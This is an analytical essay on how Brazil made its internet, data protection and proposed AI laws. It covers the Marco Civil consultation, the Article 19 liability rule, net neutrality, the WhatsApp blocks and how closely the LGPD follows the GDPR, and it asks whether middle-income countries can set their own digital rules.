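# Brazil's internet, data and AI lawmaking, and what it suggests for middle-income countries

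## The question, and how Brazil makes and enforces digital rules

Brazil has spent more than a decade writing national laws for the internet. The Marco Civil da Internet of 2014 (the Marco Civil) sets out rights and duties for internet users and companies. The general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD, its Portuguese initials) governs the use of personal data and closely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2023, the Brazilian Congress has been considering a comprehensive artificial intelligence law, Bill 2338/2023 (the AI bill). The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the other house, the Chamber of Deputies. In July 2026, it was still in a special committee there, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

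Brazil is a useful test of whether a middle-income country can write its own AI rules and whether it can influence those of other countries. The answers may well differ. A country can write a law that suits it but has no influence abroad, or it can copy a European law in a version that its neighbours then adopt.

### Rule-makers and rule-takers

The World Bank defines middle-income countries by gross national income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current bands as $1,176 to $4,635 for lower-middle income and $4,636 to $14,375 for upper-middle. Brazil, at about $10,550 in 2025, is well within the upper band. India is in the lower one, and Chile is now high-income. These classes are only a rough guide to what a state can regulate. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains that Togo moved up a class in July 2026 mainly because a census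 cut its population estimate by 11.7%. China, a major AI developer, is in the same class as Brazil.

For AI, a better dividing line may be whether a country hosts a company that builds the most capable models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no such company but still has a large market, regional influence or active regulators. These jurisdictions have to govern models that foreign companies build abroad.

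A rule-maker is a state whose own institutions decide what its law requires, and whose law changes what companies or other governments do. A rule-taker follows rules that others decided. Its legislature may have copied them, a stronger trading partner may have pressed for them, or foreign companies may apply their European rules everywhere. A country can be a rule-maker in one field and a rule-taker in another, so it is more useful to classify individual laws than whole countries.

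Writing AI rules has been easier than making them binding. Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on general-purpose AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The study responds to the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks such countries should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and concentrate on how people and firms use the models. Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record had been too limited to settle the matter.

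### The Brussels effect

Much of the debate about rule-taking centers on an idea from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, whose *The Brussels Effect* (2012) described how EU standards spread abroad through markets. Columbia Law School's account of the work contrasts this with two older routes, treaties and coercion through sanctions.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) describes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, a company follows EU rules because it needs its European customers, then applies the same rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running several. Brazilian users can gain European privacy settings this way without Brazil passing a law. In the de jure form, a foreign government adopts EU-style law, and local companies that already comply may lobby for it. Bradford adds that EU rules are precise,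 detailed and available in many languages, so a country with fewer trained regulators can save a lot of work by borrowing them.

Bradford names five conditions for a jurisdiction to set global rules through its market, and in 2021 held that only the EU met all of them. Brazil's position looks roughly like this:

1. **A large consumer market.** Companies must find it too costly to leave. The World Bank's *Brazil* page gives 212.8 million people and a real GDP of $10,716 a head in 2025, so an economy of about $2.3 trillion. That is enough to keep the big platforms interested. But income per head is lower than in any EU member state, including Bulgaria, the poorest, and it is doubtful that many companies would redesign a global product for Brazil alone.
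2. **Regulatory capacity.** The state needs institutions with the skill and power to enforce. This is probably Brazil's weakest point. The data protection law took effect in September 2020 and its penalties only in 2021, and the authority that applies it is young.
3. **The political will to write strict rules.** Bradford ties this to income per head, and argued in 2021 that Chinese consumers were not yet rich enough to want protection as strict as Europeans do. On that reasoning Brazil, poorer per head than China, should not want strict digital law either, and yet it has passed some. The likely reply is that borrowing a strict law costs much less than inventing one.
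4. **Inelastic targets.** Capital can flee a rule, but consumers mostly stay put. Brazil meets this one, as any country does when it regulates products sold to its residents.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies must prefer one version of a product worldwide. This depends on the product more than on the country. Where it holds, the strictest regulator wins, so a Brazilian rule could spread only where it goes further than Europe's.

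Companies therefore seem unlikely to spread Brazil's rules abroad in a "Brasília effect", except in niche cases. Governments are more likely to spread them, because a neighbour can copy a Brazilian statute whatever the size of Brazil's market. Cseres (2025), in *The DMA’s Brussels Effect Tested And Contested*, describes Brazil as a reference point for countries of the Global South that are building digital rules from scratch.

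The fifth condition is also the main point of dispute about AI. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written before the EU AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the act to produce both forms of the effect. They thought companies would apply EU standards abroad for medical devices and some worker-management systems, but were less sure about credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Schwab and colleagues report a newer objection. Complying with the GDPR meant rebuilding data systems, and companies did not want to maintain two, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the risk assessments and disclosures only to its European customers, at little extra cost. Others point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary by country.

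If companies can easily comply with AI rules market by market, Brazilians will not automatically get European protections, and what Congress writes matters more. If that is hard, Brazil gets much of the European regime whether or not its AI bill passes.

### Copying, adapting and three styles of law

A government that borrows foreign law can copy its duties, categories and institutions more or less as they stand, or keep its aim and adapt the parts that depend on local conditions, such as which agency enforces the law, whom it covers and how much paperwork it requires. Cseres gives the example of an early Brazilian proposal that followed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, and would have given new powers to the telecoms regulator. It failed under criticism. Its successor, Bill 4675/2025, borrows from Germany, Britain and Japan instead, and works through Brazil's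 existing competition law and competition authority.

The usual worry about copying foreign rules is that a country will lack the staff to apply them. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence: Between the Switch and Innovation* warns that reproducing EU rules without matching capacity may hold back AI development in Brazil. The EU rules also keep changing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that a 2026 amending package extends the AI Act's start dates to 2028, so a country that copied the 2024 text faithfully would already be out of step with Europe.

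Three terms for styles of lawmaking recur in the Brazilian debates. The first describes how a law is made, and the other two describe what it contains.

Participatory lawmaking lets people outside government comment on a draft while it can still change. The Marco Civil, which the government drafted through an open online consultation, is the standard example. Public hearings are more limited, since legislators choose who speaks. The Chamber held twelve hearings on the AI bill between May and September 2025, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados.

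A rights-based law gives affected people claims they can enforce. Under the GDPR, for instance, a person can demand to see the data a company holds on them and have it corrected or erased.

A risk-based law imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of technology. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the EU AI Act bans a few practices and imposes heavy duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most other systems face light duties or none.

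The two designs mix easily. Even the GDPR requires companies to tell people about a data breach only when the risk to them is high.

### How a bill becomes law

An ordinary bill must pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber and the Senate. According to Geledés (2023), a Brazilian civil society organisation, such a bill can come from any member or committee of either house, the President, the Supreme Court and other higher courts, the Prosecutor-General, or citizens by petition.

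A bill goes first to committees in the house where it starts. Some judge its substance, one checks whether it is constitutional, and another looks at the cost if it affects the budget. When a bill in the Chamber would go to more than three subject committees, a single special committee replaces them all. A special committee of this kind is now handling the AI bill.

In each committee, one legislator serves as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes the report on which the others vote and can replace the whole text with a substitute, so lobbyists pay close attention to who gets the post. Amazonas Virtual (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Chamber passed a budget bill as revised by its rapporteur, Danilo Forte, who had narrowed the range of years it covered. The bill then went back to the Senate for another vote.

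How quickly a bill moves through Congress depends on the procedure. A training text from the TSE, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, explains that the ordinary procedure includes every stage and has no deadline, so a bill can sit for years without being rejected. Under constitutional urgency, Congress must decide within fixed periods. A shortened procedure lets committees pass a bill without a vote of the full house.

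If the second house approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the President. If the second house amends it, the first house makes the final decision to accept or reject the changes. In December 2024, for example, the Chamber rejected the Senate's changes to the consumption tax reform bill by 328 votes to 18 and sent the text for signature, Itabira Online reported. The AI bill began in the Senate, so the Chamber can rewrite it, but senators will decide whether to keep its changes.

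The President then signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it. Congress reviews each veto and can override it with an absolute majority in both houses.

The President can also issue a provisional measure, which has the force of law from the day it is published. Under the Constitution's section on the legislative process, it lapses unless Congress converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days, which can be extended by another 60. Provisional measures can create a public body or a legal duty quickly, but they leave little room for consultation.

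### Who enforces

Five institutions come up repeatedly. The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) brings together government, business, academics and civil society to coordinate the internet in Brazil, and its role is mainly advisory. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the LGPD and is the proposed coordinator of AI supervision. Cade, the competition authority, polices mergers and abuses of market power. The Supreme Court decides constitutional questions and can reinterpret a statute or strike it down. The electoral court, the TSE, runs elections and writes binding rules for campaigns, including online ones.

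The two courts can change the rules for platforms while Congress is still debating. Brazil has no AI statute, but civil liability law and the rules for banks, insurers and health companies already apply to AI systems, according to Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act*.

### Six questions for each case

The Brazilian laws and bills differ a good deal in subject, but the same six questions can be put to all of them.

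1. Who drafted the rules, and who could comment?
2. What did the comments change? A consultation can draw thousands of contributions and leave the text as it was.
3. Which foreign text or pressure counted? The source may be a European model, but it may equally be an American tariff threat.
4. Who enforces the rules, and with what staff, money and powers?
5. Did large companies comply, and if so, was it because of Brazilian law or because they had already changed their product for Europe?
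6. Did anyone abroad follow?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because similar texts don't show that one country learned from another. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a risk-based approach in AI bills from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico and in a Peruvian law. Some drafters in the other four countries may have learned from Brazil, or all five countries may have drawn on the same European text. Only evidence about the drafting, such as who advised whom and which bill came first, can distinguish these explanations.

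## The Marco Civil: an internet law drafted through open consultation, 2009 to 2014

The Marco Civil began as an alternative to a criminal law. *Inovadora e democrática. Mas e daí?* (Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás, 2015) counts 26 proposals for regulating the internet in Congress in December 2009. A cybercrime bill caused the most alarm, because its critics thought it would turn ordinary users into offenders.

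### The Azeredo bill

Deputy Luiz Piauhylino introduced the cybercrime bill in 1999, and the Chamber passed a version in 2003. The bill was nicknamed after Eduardo Azeredo, its rapporteur in the Senate. *Direito, democracia e cultura digital* (Brito Cruz, 2015) tells the bill's history, relying heavily on the work of Paulo Rená Santarém, an activist who later managed the Marco Civil consultation, so the account comes largely from the bill's opponents.

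In 2006 Azeredo proposed that every internet user register with copies of original identity documents, but he dropped this the following year. The version the Senate passed in 2008 instead required access providers to keep users' records for three years and to report complaints that pointed to a crime to the authorities in secret. It also punished people who obtained or transferred data from a network without the required authorisation. Opponents noted that a browser copies every page it opens into the computer's memory, so visiting a website might count as a crime. Supporters replied that the police were finding harmful conduct that no statute punished, and that Brazil's law needed to match the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty.

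An online petition against the bill had 160,000 signatures by December 2008. Campaigners called it the "digital AI-5", after the 1968 decree with which Brazil's military government suspended civil liberties. Ronaldo Lemos, who headed the Center for Technology and Society at the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), had already argued in 2007 that Brazil should settle the civil rights and duties of users and companies before it wrote criminal law for the internet.

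President Lula took up the idea in June 2009 at a free software forum in Porto Alegre, where he criticised Azeredo's bill and asked the Ministry of Justice for a civil law. The Ministry of Communications would have been the more obvious choice, but its minister had supported the bill as a senator.

### How the consultation worked

The Ministry of Justice's office of legislative affairs ran the consultation with the FGV center as technical partner. The ministry's computing department could not build a site quickly, so an official, Guilherme Almeida, opened a blog on CulturaDigital.br, a Ministry of Culture platform that ran on WordPress. Anyone could register, use a pseudonym, comment on individual paragraphs and reply to others. There was no voting. Almeida told Bragatto and colleagues that a poll of such a narrow group would have had no statistical value and would have encouraged organised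 campaigns. The ministry kept the right to write the final text.

From 29 October to 17 December 2009, participants discussed principles under three headings: individual and collective rights, the responsibilities of companies and other actors, and guidelines for government. Three officials then wrote a draft bill with help from the FGV researchers. They drew on the Constitution and on a list of principles from the Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br. From 8 April 2010 into late May, participants commented on each article of the draft.

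| | Principles, 2009 | Draft bill, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, official count | more than 800 | 1,141 |
| Individuals taking part | 118 | 152 |
| Companies and other organisations | 15 | 35 |

Brito Cruz counts 254 individuals and 43 organisations as participants, including those who wrote by e-mail in 2010. He counts those who took part twice only once. Another 34 contributions came from Brazilian diplomatic missions, which described the internet laws of their host countries at the Foreign Ministry's request, giving the drafters a survey of foreign law.

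The counts of comments vary more. Bragatto and colleagues found 686 in 2009, excluding automatic links from other sites. Their companion study, *A segunda fase da consulta do marco civil da internet* (Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás, 2015), gives the official figure for 2010. Slides from 2010 on the website of IEA-USP, the University of São Paulo's institute for advanced studies, give a higher total of 2,300 for both years, and 77,000 visits to the draft bill.

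Few people took part, and only about a quarter of Brazilian households had internet access at the time. Fourteen accounts wrote two-thirds of the 686 comments made in 2009, and four accounts, which apparently belonged to two people, wrote 244. Brito Cruz concluded that these two had not captured the process. They seem to have been technology specialists with no tie to a business lobby, and the ministry did not adopt their general hostility to regulation. People who wrote less but argued more carefully had more influence.

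Companies mostly avoided the online debate. The telecoms firms Claro and Embratel, broadcasters, and the software and record industries sent letters or e-mails instead. Many organisations that did use the site posted in the last few days of the consultation. The ministry published the letters, but participants had little chance to answer them. The online discussion was therefore mostly among people who already disliked the Azeredo bill.

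Bragatto and colleagues compared the positions people took in the 2009 consultation with the draft that followed, and found that the ministry had fully or partly adopted 54% of them. The share hardly changed when they removed the two most prolific commenters. But it probably overstates the public's influence, because 63% of the comments agreed with the ministry's opening texts, and a comment that supports what the government already plans counts as adopted even if nobody reads it.

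Influence is easier to see in particular edits. After São Paulo's consumer protection agency pointed out that the Constitution pairs free enterprise with consumer protection, the ministry paired them in the bill too. Many participants complained about the quality of their connections, and the final bill gave customers a right to the quality they had paid for.

### One clause that changed: liability for users' posts

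The most important change concerned whether a website should pay for damage caused by a user's post. Some state courts held platforms automatically liable, reasoning that they had accepted the risk by going into the business, while the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, had rejected automatic liability.

The April 2010 draft used a version of notice-and-takedown. A platform that received a complaint about a post and left it up would become liable for it. The person who posted it could send a counter-notice, but the draft set no deadlines.

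Two legal scholars, Marcel Leonardi and Marcelo Thompson, then argued about this at length on the site. Leonardi objected that a platform gains almost nothing from defending one user's post and risks a lawsuit if it does, so it would delete whatever anyone complained about. A private company would in effect be doing a judge's job. He wanted liability to begin only when a platform disobeyed a court order. Thompson thought this would be slow and would flood the courts. He preferred to improve the notice system, so that the platform would forward the complaint to the author, who could either accept the post's removal or take full responsibility for it. He expected that many people who had posted unlawful material would not bother to defend it.

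After about 25 days the ministry crossed out its clause and posted the opposite rule for comment, under which a provider could be liable only if it ignored a court order to remove the content. Almeida described the switch as partly an experiment, because both sides had run out of new arguments about the original text. The court-order rule stayed in the bill that went to Congress.

The rule also suited large platforms, which would not have to assess every complaint. Thompson later wrote that Leonardi had drafted it and had become Google's public policy director in Brazil in April 2011. As far as Thompson knew, Leonardi had no professional relationship with Google when he proposed the wording a year earlier. Thompson also criticised the rule for putting free expression above privacy and honour, an order of priority he thought came from American law.

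Brazil's rule lay between American and European law. The US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most such claims altogether. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a host can lose its protection once it knows about illegal content, even without a court order.

### Stalled in Congress

President Dilma Rousseff, Lula's successor, sent the bill to the Chamber in August 2011. It went to a special committee, with Alessandro Molon of the governing Workers' Party as rapporteur. He held hearings in six state capitals with 62 speakers and put the text online again, which brought in about 140 proposed amendments. The Chamber then put the bill on its voting agenda at least six times without voting on it.

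Telecoms companies opposed net neutrality, the rule that a network must treat all traffic alike. Broadcasters wanted copyright complaints resolved faster than they would be in court, and the police wanted more data. The government's allies had arranged for a reduced Azeredo bill to pass after the Marco Civil, but the Chamber approved the criminal measures first, in November 2012. Only four of the bill's 23 articles survived.

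In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. Later reports on Brazilian television showed that the NSA had spied on Rousseff's government and the state oil company, Petrobras. Rousseff cancelled a visit to the United States, protested at the United Nations and, in September, put the Marco Civil under constitutional urgency. If the Chamber did not vote within 45 days, the bill would block most of its other business.

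The bill contained little about spying, so the government asked for additions. The most controversial was data localisation, a requirement that commercial internet services store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Molon argued that this would stop foreign companies from claiming that Brazilian law did not reach their servers. More than 40 companies and business associations wrote to Congress in October 2013 to object. They argued that security depends on how a company protects data rather than where it keeps it, and that Brazilian firms would lose access to cheaper cloud services abroad. Internet companies that had liked the bill for its liability rule now opposed it.

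The government gave up data localisation on 18 March 2014. Article 11 instead applies Brazilian privacy law whenever at least one step in a company's collection, storage or processing of data happens in Brazil. It covers foreign companies that offer services to the Brazilian public.

Eduardo Cunha, who led the Chamber's second-largest party, sided with the telecoms companies. His party was nominally part of the government, but he was in revolt against it. He argued that neutrality would make internet plans more expensive. Molon kept the neutrality rule but compromised on who would set its details. The President would do so by decree, after consulting both CGI.br, whose principles had included neutrality, and Anatel, the telecoms regulator that the companies preferred.

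Supporters of the original text lost the dispute over logs. Identifying an anonymous user normally takes two logs. The online service's log shows which internet address someone used and when, and the access provider's log shows which customer had that address. The 2011 bill required only access providers to keep their logs. According to an activist whose account Brito Cruz cites, six parties refused to support the bill unless online services had to keep logs too, a change the Federal Police was lobbying for.

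| Issue | Bill of 2011 | Law of 2014 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for users' posts | Only after a court order | Same general rule | None adopted |
| Copyright | Same as other posts | Left to a separate law | Broadcasters, Ministry of Culture |
| Intimate images | Same as other posts | Removal on notice from a person shown | Legislators, after two girls' suicides |
| Logs of online services | Voluntary | Six months, for commercial services | Federal Police, six parties |
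| Personal data | Vague duties | Consent, stated purposes, deletion | Government, after Snowden |
| Foreign companies | No rule | Brazilian law applies | Government, after Snowden |
| Net neutrality | General rule | Same rule, details by decree | Telecoms firms and their opponents |

Lemos defended the copyright concession, arguing that the bill would otherwise have died. Other activists accused the negotiators of creating private censorship. The Chamber passed the bill in March 2014 and the Senate in April. Rousseff signed it on 23 April at NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo, where some activists protested against the log requirement.

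### What the law provides

Article 19 states its purpose as securing freedom of expression and preventing censorship. Its terms are:

- **Main rule.** A provider of internet applications, which means an online service such as a social network, can be civilly liable for damage from third-party content only if it fails to act after a specific court order. It must make the content that the order identifies as infringing unavailable, within the scope and technical limits of its service and by the deadline. The rule gives way where other legislation provides otherwise.
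- **Paragraph 1.** The order is void unless it identifies the content clearly enough for the provider to locate it without doubt.
- **Paragraph 2.** The rule applies to copyright and related rights only if a specific law so provides, and that law must respect freedom of expression.
- **Paragraph 3.** People can bring claims over honour, reputation or personality rights in the small claims courts.
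- **Paragraph 4.** A judge can order removal before the final decision if there is clear proof and a risk of serious harm, taking into account the public's interest in the content.

Article 19 limits a platform's liability for leaving posts up, but does not stop it from removing them under its own terms of use. Article 21 makes an exception for nudity and private sexual acts, making the platform liable if a person shown asks for removal and it does not act promptly. These liability rules stood until June 2025, when the Supreme Court narrowed Article 19.

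Other articles set out users' rights. Article 7 of *Lei nº 12.965* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2014) describes internet access as essential to the exercise of citizenship and protects the secrecy of communications except under a court order. Article 9 requires network operators to treat data packets equally, whatever their content, origin, destination, service, device or application. They can make exceptions only for indispensable technical reasons or to give priority to emergency services. Access providers must keep connection logs for one year and may not record which online services their customers use. The authorities need a court order to see connection logs or logs of the use of online services.

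Under Article 12, breaches of the privacy rules can lead to warnings, fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, and the suspension of data activities or a ban on them. But the law created no regulator, posts or budget. Brito Cruz thought the Ministry of Justice's consumer office was the natural enforcer but doubted that it had the staff.

### Net neutrality and zero-rated plans

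The government consulted online again before it wrote the decree implementing the law. *A primeira fase da consulta pública da regulamentação do Marco Civil* (Nicolás, Sampaio and colleagues, 2017) reports that the site received more than 60,000 hits and about 1,200 comments. Rousseff signed Decree 8.771 on 11 May 2016, the day before the Senate suspended her from office during her impeachment.

Decree 8,771 of May 2016 lets operators manage traffic for reasons such as security and congestion, but bars them from prioritising packets under commercial deals or favouring their own applications (available in English in Licks Attorneys, *Internet Bill of Rights and Decree #8,771 of May 11th 2016*, 2021). Anatel, the consumer office and the competition authorities share supervision.

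The hard case was zero-rating, in which the operator does not count the use of certain applications, often WhatsApp or Facebook, against the customer's data allowance. Operators said that this changes the price of data but not how it is transmitted. Critics answered that customers who have used up their allowance can reach only the favoured applications, so poorer users have access to less of the internet and new competitors cannot reach them.

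The statute can be read as either banning or allowing zero-rating, the practice of not counting some applications' traffic against a customer's data allowance. Article 3, as reproduced in WIPO Lex's *Lei nº 12.965* (2014), lists among its principles both net neutrality and the freedom of business models that do not conflict with the other principles. The decree did not mention zero-rating by name. In 2017 Cade, the competition authority, closed a case that federal prosecutors had brought against the main mobile operators, and the plans stayed on sale. Net neutrality thus limited the blocking and slowing of traffic, but it did not end zero-rating, which was how most Brazilians with cheap phones experienced differences in the treatment of applications.

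### The WhatsApp blocks

Between February 2015 and July 2016, judges in four states ordered operators to block WhatsApp after the company failed to provide data for criminal investigations. The February 2015 order, from Piauí, never took effect. A 48-hour block ordered in December 2015 lasted about 12 hours, and a 72-hour block ordered in May 2016 lasted about a day. The president of the Supreme Court lifted the July 2016 block within hours. About 100 million Brazilians used the service. WhatsApp maintained that it could not hand over the messages because it did not have them.

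The judges' use of the Marco Civil to block services was questionable. Article 12 sets penalties for companies that break the privacy rules, including the suspension of "activities" that involve collecting, storing or processing data. It does not mention blocking a whole service because its owner failed to hand data to the police. But Article 11 had made foreign companies subject to Brazilian law without giving judges a practical way to enforce it, and blocking was the one measure sure to get a company's attention, though users bore most of the harm.

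The Party of the Republic challenged the suspension clauses and the provision on judicial access to private messages in the Supreme Court, according to a brief by the federal government's legal office (AGU, 2023). ITS Rio (2016), a research institute whose founders had helped develop the Marco Civil, also filed a brief on blocking. In May 2020 two justices, Rosa Weber and Edson Fachin, rejected the use of the law to block services over encrypted messages. Another justice then asked for more time, which interrupted the judgment.

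Congress also considered changes to the 2014 law. In 2016, CGI.br was tracking bills that would require providers to keep more data and others that would add exceptions to the court-order rule.

### Consultation, Snowden or bargaining?

The Marco Civil is known as a law that Brazilians wrote together online. Others attribute it to Edward Snowden's disclosures, which revived a stalled bill, and to the lobbies that rewrote it in Congress.

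The Snowden disclosures explain the law's timing better than the consultation does. The bill sat in the Chamber for two years, then became law within about seven months of Rousseff's urgency request. But the disclosures also slowed it down, because they led the government to propose data localisation, which lost it the support of the internet companies. The consultation had given Rousseff a bill that was ready to be declared urgent and had an organised movement behind it.

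The consultation may have had its largest effect before Congress voted on anything. While it was running, the Azeredo bill lost momentum, and the government's allies used the prospect of a civil law to keep that criminal bill off the agenda. Brito Cruz concludes that the consultation worked as a political strategy for this purpose. His evidence comes partly from interviews with the people who ran it, who had an interest in believing this, but what happened to the Azeredo bill supports their account.

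The consultation influenced some clauses of the law more than others. The general liability rule came out of the public debate in 2010 and survived attempts in Congress to bring back notice-and-takedown. Net neutrality also survived, but it came from CGI.br's principles and got much less discussion online than it later did in the Chamber. The stronger privacy provisions drew on a separate data protection draft the Ministry of Justice already had. The requirement to keep logs went against what many participants had asked for.

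Only a few hundred people took part in the 2010 consultation, and the decisive exchange was between two law professors. It was closer to an expert review that anyone could read and join than to broad public participation. Such an open process, run by officials willing to reverse their own draft, is still unusual, and it cost little. Its limits became clear when the bargaining moved to Congress, where the rapporteur gave the Federal Police and the broadcaster Globo most of what they had failed to win from the ministry during the consultation.

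## The data protection law: how far Brazil copied Europe, 2010 to 2026

The Ministry of Justice tried the same open method on a personal data law while it was still preparing the Marco Civil for Congress. The project took nearly eight years to become the LGPD, which is much closer to European law than the Marco Civil is.

### Two consultations

From November 2010 to April 2011, the ministry and the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio, its partner on the Marco Civil, ran an online debate on a first draft. According to *Personal data*, an account of the early drafts, the debate drew 14,000 visits and 795 comments, about as many comments as the first round of the Marco Civil. But the government sent no bill to Congress and returned to the subject only in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures. In the meantime, a deputy, Milton Monti, had introduced his own bill.

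The ministry opened a second consultation on 28 January 2015. The new draft already applied to foreign companies, covering any data collected from people in Brazil wherever the company kept its database, according to *Public Consultation on the Revised Draft Bill on Privacy and Data Protection*, a summary by the Brazilian law firm Levy & Salomão. Monteiro and Bioni's *The Latest Draft of the Brazilian Law* reports more than 1,500 comments from around the world, and the ministry adopted several of the suggestions.

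The most important change in the revised text of October 2015 was a new ground for using data, "legitimate interest". It lets a company use non-sensitive data without consent if it has a justified purpose that does not override the person's rights. *Brazil Releases Revised Draft Privacy Bill*, from the American law firm Hunton, lists this change first. Hunton runs a privacy policy centre that had filed comments in May. Businesses clearly stood to benefit from the change, but it also matched European law, which had recognised legitimate interests since 1995.

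The government could not agree on whether to create a data protection authority to enforce the law. *Privacy In Brazil*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, attributes the dispute mostly to the cost. The Ministry of Justice wanted an authority. The same dispute came back in 2018.

### The vote in 2018

Dilma Rousseff's government sent the ministry's text to Congress in 2016, and a special committee of the Chamber spent two years combining it with Monti's bill. The committee held eleven public hearings, according to the Brazilian consumer organisation Idec (2018). The rapporteur, Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil, put forward the merged text, and the Chamber approved it by consensus on 29 May 2018. The Senate passed it on 10 July, and President Michel Temer signed it on 14 August.

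The bill had unusually broad support. Monti came from the Party of the Republic, Rousseff from the Workers' Party, and Temer had taken office when Congress removed her. Digital rights groups lobbied for the bill through the Rights in Network Coalition, which they had formed in 2016. Businesses had gained "legitimate interest" as a legal ground for processing personal data.

Three outside events may have helped the bill pass. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, four days before the Chamber voted, and it covered Brazilian companies with European customers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, broke in March. Brazil had also applied in 2017 to join the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that has had privacy guidelines since 1980. The evidence is strongest for the GDPR, because its influence is visible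 in the law's text. For the other two, the evidence is mainly the timing. The committee began work in 2016, before either of them, so at most they explain why Congress finished the bill when it did.

Temer vetoed the articles that created a data protection authority. Under the Constitution, only the President can propose bills that create executive bodies, and this authority came from a merged text in Congress. For four months Brazil had a data protection law that was not yet in force and no authority to enforce it.

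### What Brazil copied and what it changed

The table compares the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) with the current LGPD, available in English as IAPP's *Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD, English translation)* (2020). In both laws, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to use the data.

| Subject | GDPR | LGPD | Brazil's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations in the EU, and foreign ones that sell to people there or monitor them | Anyone who processes data in Brazil, serves people there or collects data there | Copied |
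| Grounds for using data | Six | The same six, plus research, legal proceedings, health care and credit protection | Adapted; credit protection is local |
| Access to one's data | Normally within a month | Full answer within 15 days | Copied, with a shorter deadline |
| Right to object | Against any use based on legitimate interests | Only if the use breaks the law | Adapted, weaker |
| Impact assessments | Required before high-risk uses | Required if the regulator asks | Adapted, weaker |
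| Data protection officer | Required for public bodies and some companies | Required for all controllers, with exemptions for small ones | Adapted, stricter |
| Automated decisions | Restricted, with a right to human intervention | Allowed, with a right to a review | Adapted, weaker |
| Regulator | Independent authority in each country | One authority, under the Presidency until 2022 | Adapted |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction | Adapted, weaker |

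Brazil's law is closest to the European text in its definitions and basic principles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which assesses Brazilian law in detail, calls the wording of one central principle almost identical. Under this principle, a company may use data only for a specific purpose it has told the person about.

The credit-protection ground is the most distinctive addition. European credit bureaus usually rely on legitimate interests, so they have to weigh those interests against the rights of the people whose debts they record. Article 7 of the LGPD gives lenders and bureaus a separate ground that does not explicitly require this weighing, though the law's general principles still apply. The ground does not cover sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

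Some Brazilian rules favour individuals. A judge can require a company to prove that it did nothing wrong if the customer could not easily prove that it did. In 2019 Congress also banned private health plans from using health data to select customers or assess their risk.

Other changes protect companies. About a dozen references to "commercial and industrial secrecy" limit what a company must disclose, including in the articles on access, automated decisions and data breaches. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the European Commission in its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) to watch whether the exception was restricting people's right to information or the Brazilian regulator's powers.

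The narrower right to object may matter less than it appears to in the table. Under Article 15, a company must stop using a person's data when that person tells it to, subject to the public interest. The Commission reads this as an indirect right to object, about as wide as the European one. That is a generous reading of a short clause, and its practical value depends on whether the regulator and the courts adopt it.

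### What a fine could cost

Take an invented online retailer with R$10 billion of yearly revenue in Brazil, which belongs to a group with R$100 billion worldwide. These are the most it could pay for a serious breach:

| Rule | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| LGPD without its cap | 2% of R$10 billion | R$200 million |
| LGPD as enacted | Fixed cap | R$50 million per infraction |
| Marco Civil, Article 12 | 10% of R$10 billion | R$1 billion |
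| GDPR, upper tier | 4% of R$100 billion | R$4 billion |

Brazil's R$50 million cap on fines takes effect once a company's revenue in Brazil passes R$2.5 billion. Larger companies face the same maximum, which is 0.5% of Brazilian revenue for a retailer with R$10 billion in sales there. Even if that retailer had no business outside Brazil, a 4% rule would allow a fine of R$400 million, eight times the Brazilian limit.

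The contrast is less sharp because the cap applies to each infraction, and four separate infractions could cost the retailer the full R$200 million. The regulator can also suspend a database or prohibit a company from processing data, which could hurt a large platform more than a R$50 million fine.

The Marco Civil, Brazil's earlier internet law, still applies alongside the LGPD and allows a fine twenty times higher for breaches of its privacy rules. But it created no specialised regulator, whereas the LGPD eventually did.

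### Imitation or a domestic project?

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), a study of privacy in messaging services, calls the LGPD "heavily inspired by the GDPR". The comparison above supports this description, and the two laws are similar enough that a lawyer who knows one can follow the other.

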